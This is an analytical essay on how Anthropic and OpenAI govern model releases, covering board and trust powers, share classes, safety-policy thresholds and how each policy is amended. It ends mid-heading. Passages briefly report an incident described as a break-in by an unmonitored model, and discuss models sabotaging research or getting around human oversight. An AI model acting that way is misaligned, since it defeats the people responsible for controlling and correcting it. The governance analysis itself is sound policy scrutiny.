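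The trust therefore had the right to elect a majority, but it had lost that majority by leaving one of its seats empty for five months. Its directors held only three of the six filled seats. Under the certificate of incorporation in force in early October, the CEO, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He would normally have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had wanted to hold back a model and the other three had disagreed.

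Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 added another group with special voting rights. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the offering, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | At most 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for seats the trust doesn't fill |
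| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders can thus normally elect three directors and the trust four. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share follows the public's votes if most of them can't agree on how to vote, and disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

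The trust does not fully control one of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, this seat belongs to a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent, but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board.

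The designated seat makes the difference between three directors and four. If the nominating committee objects, the trust needs the employees' support to be sure of a majority. They might well give it, since many join Anthropic because they worry about AI, but those who own stock also have a financial interest in the next release.

### What the trust can do about a particular model

The trust has no general right to approve releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, their approval is needed only for the choice of outside reviewers and for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. They also receive briefings and may request an external review.

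According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice doesn't stop the transfer, but it gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected.

The trustees could block an ordinary release only through the board. They could ask the directors to order management to wait, and the board could dismiss a CEO who refused. If the trust's own directors sided with the CEO, the trustees could replace them, subject to the rule about the designated seat. Finding a new director can take months, though, and management can launch a model in a day, so the trust would probably be too late to stop a company's first reckless decision. It could still change the company's leadership if such decisions continued.

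Once elected, the directors don't take orders from the trust. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An Anthropic director may therefore count the revenue lost by withholding a model as a reason to release it. Under OpenAI's charter, directors may not consider lost revenue in decisions about safety and security.

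### Changing the trust without its consent

In a company, a right of consent protects its holder's other rights. OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors because it holds a special class of stock. If the company could issue new shares that also carried votes for directors, the nonprofit might soon lose control. The California memorandum therefore requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company creates such shares. The company also needs the nonprofit's approval to change its mission, sell itself or amend its governance guidelines. These rights last as long as the nonprofit keeps its special stock, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

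Anthropic's trust may have weaker protection, because a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust call this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions and write that the required supermajority grows over time.

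The strength of the trust's position then depends on how much stockholder support the failsafe requires. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company could assess the failsafe without knowing the threshold. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* has since reported that an older version of Anthropic's certificate set the threshold at 85% of the voting power, starting one year after the trust gained the last of its board seats.

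With an 85% threshold, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block changes to the trust. If the same threshold applied to general votes after the public offering, the founders could block changes alone with their 50.1%. To change the trust, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the votes public shareholders hold.

But that threshold may no longer apply. According to loops, the certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026 has no clause that lets stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent and a supermajority of other stockholders. loops infers that any failsafe must now be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, similarly reported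 that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

The location of the clause matters because the certificate protects the share, while the trust agreement governs the trustees who vote it. Stockholders who could rewrite the agreement could change who the trustees are, how long they serve or which directors they may choose, without abolishing the share. Someone who read only the certificate would see a firm right of consent and could badly overestimate its strength.

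Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employee vote on the designated director is one way they could obstruct the trust's choices. This coalition would be much easier to assemble than 85% of all stockholders, since its members work together.

There is a reasonable case for an override, because the trustees elect their own successors and nobody outside the trust could otherwise correct them if they went wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may harm both investors and the mission. Anthropic's trustees might do both, for example by pressing the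 board to withhold a model that hospitals needed to defend against hackers.

An override fixes this only if the people who use it understand the mission better than the trustees do. Stockholders disagree about AI safety, but nearly all of them want the share price to rise, so a supermajority is most likely to form when the trust has cost them money, whether or not the trust was right.

### Companies with a controlling shareholder

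No outside trust or nonprofit elects the directors of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board and executives can overrule any safety council inside the lab. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX.

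At a company with a controlling shareholder, a safety committee could hold a valid approval right under the company's policy. But the shareholder can elect new directors, who can dissolve the committee or change the policy. At Meta and SpaceX, that shareholder is also the chief executive, so the directors depend on him for their seats, and a committee's refusal would bind him only as long as he accepted it. Controlling shareholders have legal duties to other investors, but these mainly protect the investors' money and would rarely help someone who objected to a dangerous release.

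A controlling shareholder can help safety. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year without the risk that investors would vote him out. Anthropic's founders wanted some of the same protection, and such arrangements are common. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. However, Anthropic's founders need a majority among themselves to use their votes, and those votes don't elect the trust's four directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints every director of the company. A cautious controlling shareholder may do as much for safety as either arrangement, but others can do little to stop a controlling shareholder who is reckless.

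### Is electing the board enough?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who at Anthropic can say no when its commercial interests conflict with its commitment to safety. Critics of the trust doubt that the trustees have that power. They point to the possible override, the contested fourth seat and the trustees' backgrounds. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. An earlier trustee, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to work for the US government.

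The trust has also had high turnover. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By late October he was no longer a trustee, Bernanke and Stubbs had joined, and one seat was empty. New trustees need time to learn how the company tests its models and which employees to believe. Until they do, they will probably depend on management for information and have little real authority, regardless of the powers the charter gives them.

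Defenders of the trust can argue that electing most of the board is the strongest power available within a company's structure. Under Delaware law, the board directs the company's business, and shareholders usually can't order management to do anything. The board hires and fires the CEO, and at Anthropic it must approve any change to the safety policy. By electing most of the directors, a trust can influence whether executives weaken that policy, dismiss the safety staff or train an even more dangerous model, none of which it could stop if it could only veto releases.

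The trust's power to replace directors reaches far, but such a power can be too strong to use in an ordinary dispute. OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Trustees with moderate doubts about one model are unlikely to replace directors over it, and management knows this. OpenAI's SSC can ask for a two-week delay without threatening anyone's job, which may be why it has been able to do so more than once.

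The trust's power over board seats would work better alongside a contractual right to halt a release. If Anthropic gave that right to the trust, or to a committee of the directors it elects, the trustees could act quickly on a single model and use their power over board seats only if the company ignored them. The board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October, Liddell and Narasimhan, were both elected by the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release holds when the company misses a revenue target. A committee with a written right to halt would be more likely to pass that test than trustees who can only give advice or replace the board.

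## Definitions that decide when approval is needed

Anthropic's directors and trustees can refuse to approve a Risk Report, but only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The executives will probably judge whether it does, even though the directors and trustees would be checking their decision. Many approval rights apply only under a condition like this one. If the executives can decide that the condition isn't met, the right offers little protection against them.

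### When marginal risk brings in the board and the trust

An argument from marginal risk can justify almost any release. Suppose four companies each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Each company can argue that its model adds little risk, because a novice without access to it could use one of the other three. All four models stay available, and the total risk stays high.

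Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, sets two levels of requirements for justifying a decision to go ahead by marginal risk. The lower level applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly on" marginal risk. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The higher level applies if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, and requires explicit approval of the report from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

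Anthropic does not define "major role". Suppose the executives give three reasons for going ahead: their safeguards work well, the model will speed up medical research, and rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the third reason plays a major role only when the executives would have held the model back without it, they can say the first two were enough, and no further approval is needed. If it plays a major role whenever it is one of their main reasons, the board and the trust must approve the report.

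The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the policy, so the RSO probably decides first. A director who later read the competitor analysis could object that marginal risk had played a major role. But the directors normally receive the report after the CEO and the RSO have approved it, and the policy has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

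The two bars are easy to confuse. In their summary of version 3.0 for GovAI, a research organisation, Williams and Freund write that the board and the trust must approve the report if the decision is "partly based on" a marginal risk assessment. But Anthropic already used "plays a major role" in version 3.0, so a later amendment does not explain the difference. If the summary were right, every report with a competitor analysis would need both approvals, and readers could check Anthropic's compliance fairly easily. Under the actual wording, Anthropic can publish the analysis and go ahead without either approval, as long as the analysis does not play a major role in the decision.

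### Who decides that a model is "highly capable"

Anthropic's policy requires it to obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

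The policy names four parties who may judge whether the report is significantly redacted: the RSO, the CEO, the board and the trust. The natural reading is that any one of them is enough, so the trustees can make this finding even if every executive disagrees. Williams and Freund miss this when they write that the test depends on whether "Anthropic deems" the report significantly redacted.

This spreads the power to trigger a review, because executives who wanted to avoid the finding would have to persuade both the board and the trust. The evidence is also easy to inspect. Employees who see the full report can compare it with the public version and raise concerns. By contrast, the company alone decides whether a model is highly capable, using tests that its own researchers design and interpret.

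Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four parties has a 30% chance of objecting to a doubtful set of redactions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the company also has a 30% chance of concluding that a borderline model is highly capable, the chance that both tests for requiring a review are met is 0.3 × 0.76, or about 23%. Even if a hundred parties could judge the redactions, the chance of a required review could not exceed 30%.

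Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, regardless of either test. The review may be private, however, so the public might not see the result.

There is no such way around the two other duties that depend on the "highly capable" test, which apply only once Anthropic concludes that it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay as needed to match their safety measures.

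### How Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

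Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, which applies to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case, though its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. Anthropic dropped the earlier threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. It had openly acknowledged this difficulty, but outsiders can't tell how much the difficulty influenced the change.

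The burden of proof also shifted. According to the policy's changelog, version 2.0 required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the research threshold only "if we determine" that it meets the definition. Unclear evidence therefore used to count against the company and now counts in its favour. The evidence is often unclear, as it was for Model 2 in August 2026.

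Version 3.1, from April, clarified what doubling the rate of progress means. It could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic chose the second, which is a higher threshold because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic says on its update page that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledges in the changelog that it "involves some substantive changes".

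Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the acceleration and likely to cause more. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

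Anthropic illustrates this doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, their "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3, or 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one year, so the scaleup must reach 9 × 9, or 81×, rather than 18×.

The comparison with past progress can change whether AI crosses the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed the annual scaleup from 9× to 3×, but AI brings it back up to 9×. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because one year now brings what would have taken two years at 3×. But progress is no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold is not crossed. Crossing it would take an annual scaleup of 81×, which is two years of progress at 9×.

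Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same rate. That is a sensible reason to define self-improvement by faster progress, but a weaker reason to delay external review until then. AI systems could do a large share of the company's research, and have many opportunities for sabotage, long before the pace of progress doubled. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements may make sense.

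### How OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger level and whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision.

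OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model and sends the results to the SAG. The company sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a danger level, but the scores don't decide this on their own. The SAG considers all the available evidence and can order deeper tests, such as trials with human experts. The SAG therefore has more power over whether a model needs safeguards than over whether leadership accepts them as adequate.

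OpenAI considers safeguards adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives many examples of suitable protections but sets no maximum probability of harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's requirements for what counts as sufficient as "stronger" than before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two careful people could agree that a safeguard stops 95% of attempts at misuse and still disagree about whether that is sufficient.

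OpenAI also has a marginal risk clause. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause does not require the board's approval. Part of its trigger is another developer's action, which outsiders may be able to check, whereas Anthropic's trigger depends on how much an argument influenced its executives.

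But marginal risk can also affect an OpenAI decision without this clause. When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' models. The SAG could therefore accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and describe this as an ordinary finding of sufficiency. Since OpenAI would not have lowered its requirements, it could argue that it had nothing to acknowledge publicly.

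The timing of a threshold decision can matter as much as its wording. OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model, for example, depends on when the company places a model at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large paused training run. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

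OpenAI showed caution by acting before it was certain. However, it never publicly said both that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were inadequate, so it was never clear that the duty to halt all development applied. In its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If the Preparedness Framework required this, the duty would have applied to Astra from 7 August until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

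### Models that stay inside the company

Companies wrote many of the clauses that trigger approval with public release in mind. This makes sense for misuse, since a few thousand employees are much less likely than millions of strangers to include a terrorist. It makes less sense for sabotage by the model itself, because Anthropic expects that danger, in the near term, to apply mostly to AI systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves. Such systems could influence how the companies train and test later ones.

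Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but cover an internal model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. Under version 3.0, those risks could come from any of the policy's main dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but under version 3.4 they must come from misalignment or automated research. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens could therefore stay out of the reports until its release. Read literally, the clause could also let an internal model drop out of the next report after an earlier one had covered it, because its risks would no longer exceed those already covered.

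One part of Anthropic's definition leaves less room for judgement. Anthropic's reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company could still argue about what counts as "large-scale", but its staff can see how they are using a model much more easily than they can estimate the model's effect on the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers important agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. The requirements depend on the type of danger. In the framework's main table, only a High rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A High rating for AI self-improvement requires security controls, although a model with this rating would probably do most of its work inside the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal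 deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around human oversight.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how such a trigger can fail even when people act in good faith. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The people who decided how closely to monitor the model relied on the same mistaken estimate that made it dangerous to leave the model unmonitored.

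### One model, two judges

Much can depend on who applies a definition. Suppose Anthropic uses a hypothetical model, Heron, internally and plans to release it under version 3.4 of its policy. The company's forecasters expect an effective scaleup of between 50× and 110× over the next year with Heron's help, compared with a baseline of 9×. They agree that automation would explain most of the acceleration and would probably lead to further acceleration.

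The draft Risk Report finds that the risk across the industry is high. Its reasons for releasing Heron are strong safeguards, large benefits for medicine, and the availability of equally dangerous models from rivals. The public version omits most details of how Anthropic monitors Heron, and the trustees consider it significantly redacted.

In the first run, the CEO and the RSO apply the other two tests. They take the middle of the forecast, 80×, and conclude that progress will fall just short of the 81× that counts as a doubling. They also believe that the safeguards and medical benefits would justify the release without any comparison with rivals.

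In the second run, the trustees apply those two tests to the same evidence. They conclude that a forecast with almost half its range above 81× is enough to "expect" a doubling. They find the medical benefits speculative and doubt that the executives would have gone ahead if no rival had a similar model.

| Question | The CEO and RSO judge | The trustees judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is Heron highly capable? | No | Yes |
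| Does marginal risk play a major role? | No | Yes |
| Must the report compare Anthropic with competitors? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the CEO and RSO approve the report? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the board and the trust approve it? | No | Yes |
| Must Anthropic obtain an external review? | Only if the trust requests one | Yes |
| Could Anthropic have a duty to delay? | No | Yes, depending on its competitors |

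The most important difference between the two runs is that only the second requires the board and the trust to approve the report. In the first, the trustees can still request an external review, but they can't give themselves the right to approve the report. In the second, they could refuse to approve it until they had read the review. The policy does not otherwise require the review to finish before the board and the trust decide.

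Anthropic could reduce this difference by treating marginal risk as it treats redactions, so that any one of the CEO, the RSO, the board or the trust could find that marginal risk played a major role. But this would cause more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly made this finding in 5% of cases, independently of the others, at least one would do so in about 19%. The trust could also then decide when its own approval was needed, and might come to require it for every report. A milder change would require the executives, before approving the report, to send the directors and trustees a written explanation of why marginal risk did not play a major role.

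### Why companies avoid fixed definitions

Companies have good reasons not to fix every definition in advance. Anthropic once planned to have its board approve its tests beforehand, but dropped the idea in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe they were not needed at the threshold it first set.

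More recently, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. A safety framework that had defined its highest danger level as 95% on the original test could not have distinguished Astra from a much more dangerous successor. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI began rewriting it as its models approached or reached the highest levels it had imagined then.

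Fixed definitions can also create bad incentives. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's justifications for version 3.0. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Lighter consequences make it easier for a company to be honest about a model's abilities.

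A company has the same incentive whenever it judges whether its model has crossed a threshold with consequences it wants to avoid, however flexible the definition. Anthropic still has a reason not to call a model highly capable, because it might then have to delay development. Its argument is therefore a good reason to let definitions change, but it also suggests that someone with less at stake should apply them. An outside judge would know less about the model and would need access to the company's evidence, which are real drawbacks. Williams and Freund, who on balance support the new policy, still think Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework".

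For some duties, simplifying the trigger may work better than changing who decides whether it has been met. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did not have to predict the future of AI research to apply that rule. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly began to require monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as the earlier Sol. These comparisons also go out of date, but they err on the side of caution, because as models improve, more of them exceed the old standard. A company that finds this too burdensome has to change the rule openly instead of quietly concluding that it doesn't apply.

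## Who can rewrite the policy

The power to amend a safety policy can outrank the power to approve or refuse individual releases, because someone who can amend the policy can abolish the approval right. Suppose a company's policy forbids it to release a model before outside experts have tested it, and the chief executive wants to release one on Friday without the tests. The executive could break the rule and risk a scandal. But an executive who could also amend the policy might delete the rule on Thursday, and Friday's release would then comply.

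A party has what Hohfeld called an immunity if nobody else can change its legal position. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to refuse an outside reviewer but no immunity, because the company can amend the policy to remove that power without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected because its power to halt a release is based on the California memorandum.

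### How Anthropic amends its policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The board may approve a change even if the trustees object. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date, so the public may first learn of a weaker rule on the day it takes effect.

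The right to propose changes gives its holder influence over the policy, even when someone else must approve them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy's strictness runs from 0 to 10. The current policy is at 8, the directors would prefer 6, and management would prefer 3. If the directors can only accept or reject a proposal, they will accept anything between 4 and 8, because it is closer to 6 than the current policy is. Management can therefore propose a policy just above 4 and get it. If the current policy were already at 3, management could keep it there by proposing nothing.

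Real directors can also send a proposal back, and since they can dismiss the CEO, they can press for a stricter one. But a board that relies on management to draft the changes will mostly choose between management's draft and the existing text. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes together, so the RSO can apparently block a weaker policy by refusing to join the proposal, at least until the company appoints a new RSO.

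Anthropic can also change a good deal without amending the policy. It keeps its detailed safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it shares with the board and the trust but may revise without their approval. If it departs from the protections described in a Risk Report, it generally only has to disclose noteworthy changes in a later report. Staff can change a rule by interpreting it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tests of autonomy named in the first version of the policy, although one reading of that version required a policy update first. The company thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been, but it replaced the old ones without settling whether the policy had to be amended.

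### What changed between versions 1.0 and 3.4

Version 2.0 (October 2024) dropped the plan for the board to approve tests in advance. Later review can't fully replace advance approval, because a board that approves a test before anyone has run it can't adjust the pass mark to suit the result.

The same version let Anthropic go six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. Anthropic had just finished a round three days late, a trivial delay that it reported voluntarily, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Extending the interval was part of its response to the missed deadline, and an outsider would need to know a lot about its testing to judge whether that was wise.

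In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped another commitment to decide things in advance. It no longer promised to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in distinct levels.

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

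The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic amended the policy twice in 2025, so a randomly chosen day that year had about a 4% chance (2 × 8 ÷ 365) of falling in the eight days after an amendment. But an innocent explanation is that staff who are about to apply a standard for the first time read it closely and find requirements that make little sense.

Anthropic also gave a substantive reason. The biological threats covered by ASL-3 involve many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards in general) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applied when Anthropic published version 2.1 six weeks earlier. The company made the change only when the old wording was about to apply to a product.

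Amendments in 2026 expanded oversight in one respect and reduced it in another. Version 3.2, released in April, gave the trust its powers over external reviews and required the company to brief it regularly. Before version 3.4, released in July, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to a completely unredacted Risk Report. The company now has to give it to only 200 people, and the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information was both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

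That is a reasonable security measure, but it weakens a check on the executives. Employees can't object to a bad argument in a passage they haven't read, and the policy does not specify who chooses the 200. Version 3.4 also added a small check by requiring Anthropic to disclose the existence of any redaction in the public report.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note that this implied the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The new version removed that language and moved the demanding security standards for future models into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

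People disagree about how firm the old commitment was. It always had an exception in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But Anthropic still writes in its change log that version 2.0 maintained "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", so readers who took this for a promise were right, even if they had missed the footnote.

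The old commitment also gave the directors more power than it seemed to. If the safeguards weren't ready, the executives could wait, rely on the footnote, or ask the board to amend the policy. Unless the footnote applied, the board could therefore block the release by refusing the amendment. The directors gave up most of that power when they approved version 3.0, because the executives can now go ahead in many of the same cases without an amendment.

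In return, the directors and trustees got the approval rule for marginal risk, which version 3.0 also introduced. The rule covers much the same situation as the old footnote did, where Anthropic lowers its standards because its rivals have lower ones. The exchange would have been roughly equal if the directors or trustees could decide for themselves when the new rule applied.

Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no specific commitment applies. A company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it, so nobody could use this wording to show that a release broke the policy.

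Anthropic recorded this change less clearly than many smaller ones. The policy requires the company to list the differences between versions in a change log. The log has a full paragraph on version 2.2, which amended a single footnote. In the entry for version 3.0, Anthropic describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate post, but doesn't mention the pause. Anthropic's update page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

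### How OpenAI amends its framework

At OpenAI, the people who apply the Preparedness Framework can also change it. Under version 2, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through "the standard decision-making process". The CEO or a designee therefore decides, and can presumably do so without waiting for the SAG, as they can when approving a release. The board may reverse the decision. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing a change before it takes effect.

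The Safety and Security Committee may have a stronger role than this suggests, because weakening the framework seems to fall under its approval right over safety and security. Outsiders can't tell whether that right covers amendments without seeing the contract that grants it.

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists who may propose updates to it, including the SAG, the general counsel and the chief information security officer. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. The section titled "Update and approval process" doesn't name anyone who must approve an update. The document relies on the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment, so OpenAI could change those details by amending only the Preparedness Framework.

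OpenAI published the first version of the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The first version rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Version 2 keeps only High and Critical, and lets OpenAI release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the lower levels helped people compare models on a scale from no danger to critical danger.

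OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. The criticism has merit because a model that refuses to answer the test questions can look harmless even if a determined user could get around the refusals. But the old method produced a score that limited what the CEO could release. Now the SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the CEO can disagree with its judgment.

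Version 2 also covers fewer risks. OpenAI now applies its full process only to abilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, that it can measure, and that meet three further criteria. It therefore removed persuasion, which it handles through its rules on political campaigning and other misuse, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Risks taken off the main list lose their approval steps, so the framework would not require a SAG recommendation or a CEO decision just because a model became extremely good at manipulating voters.

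### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

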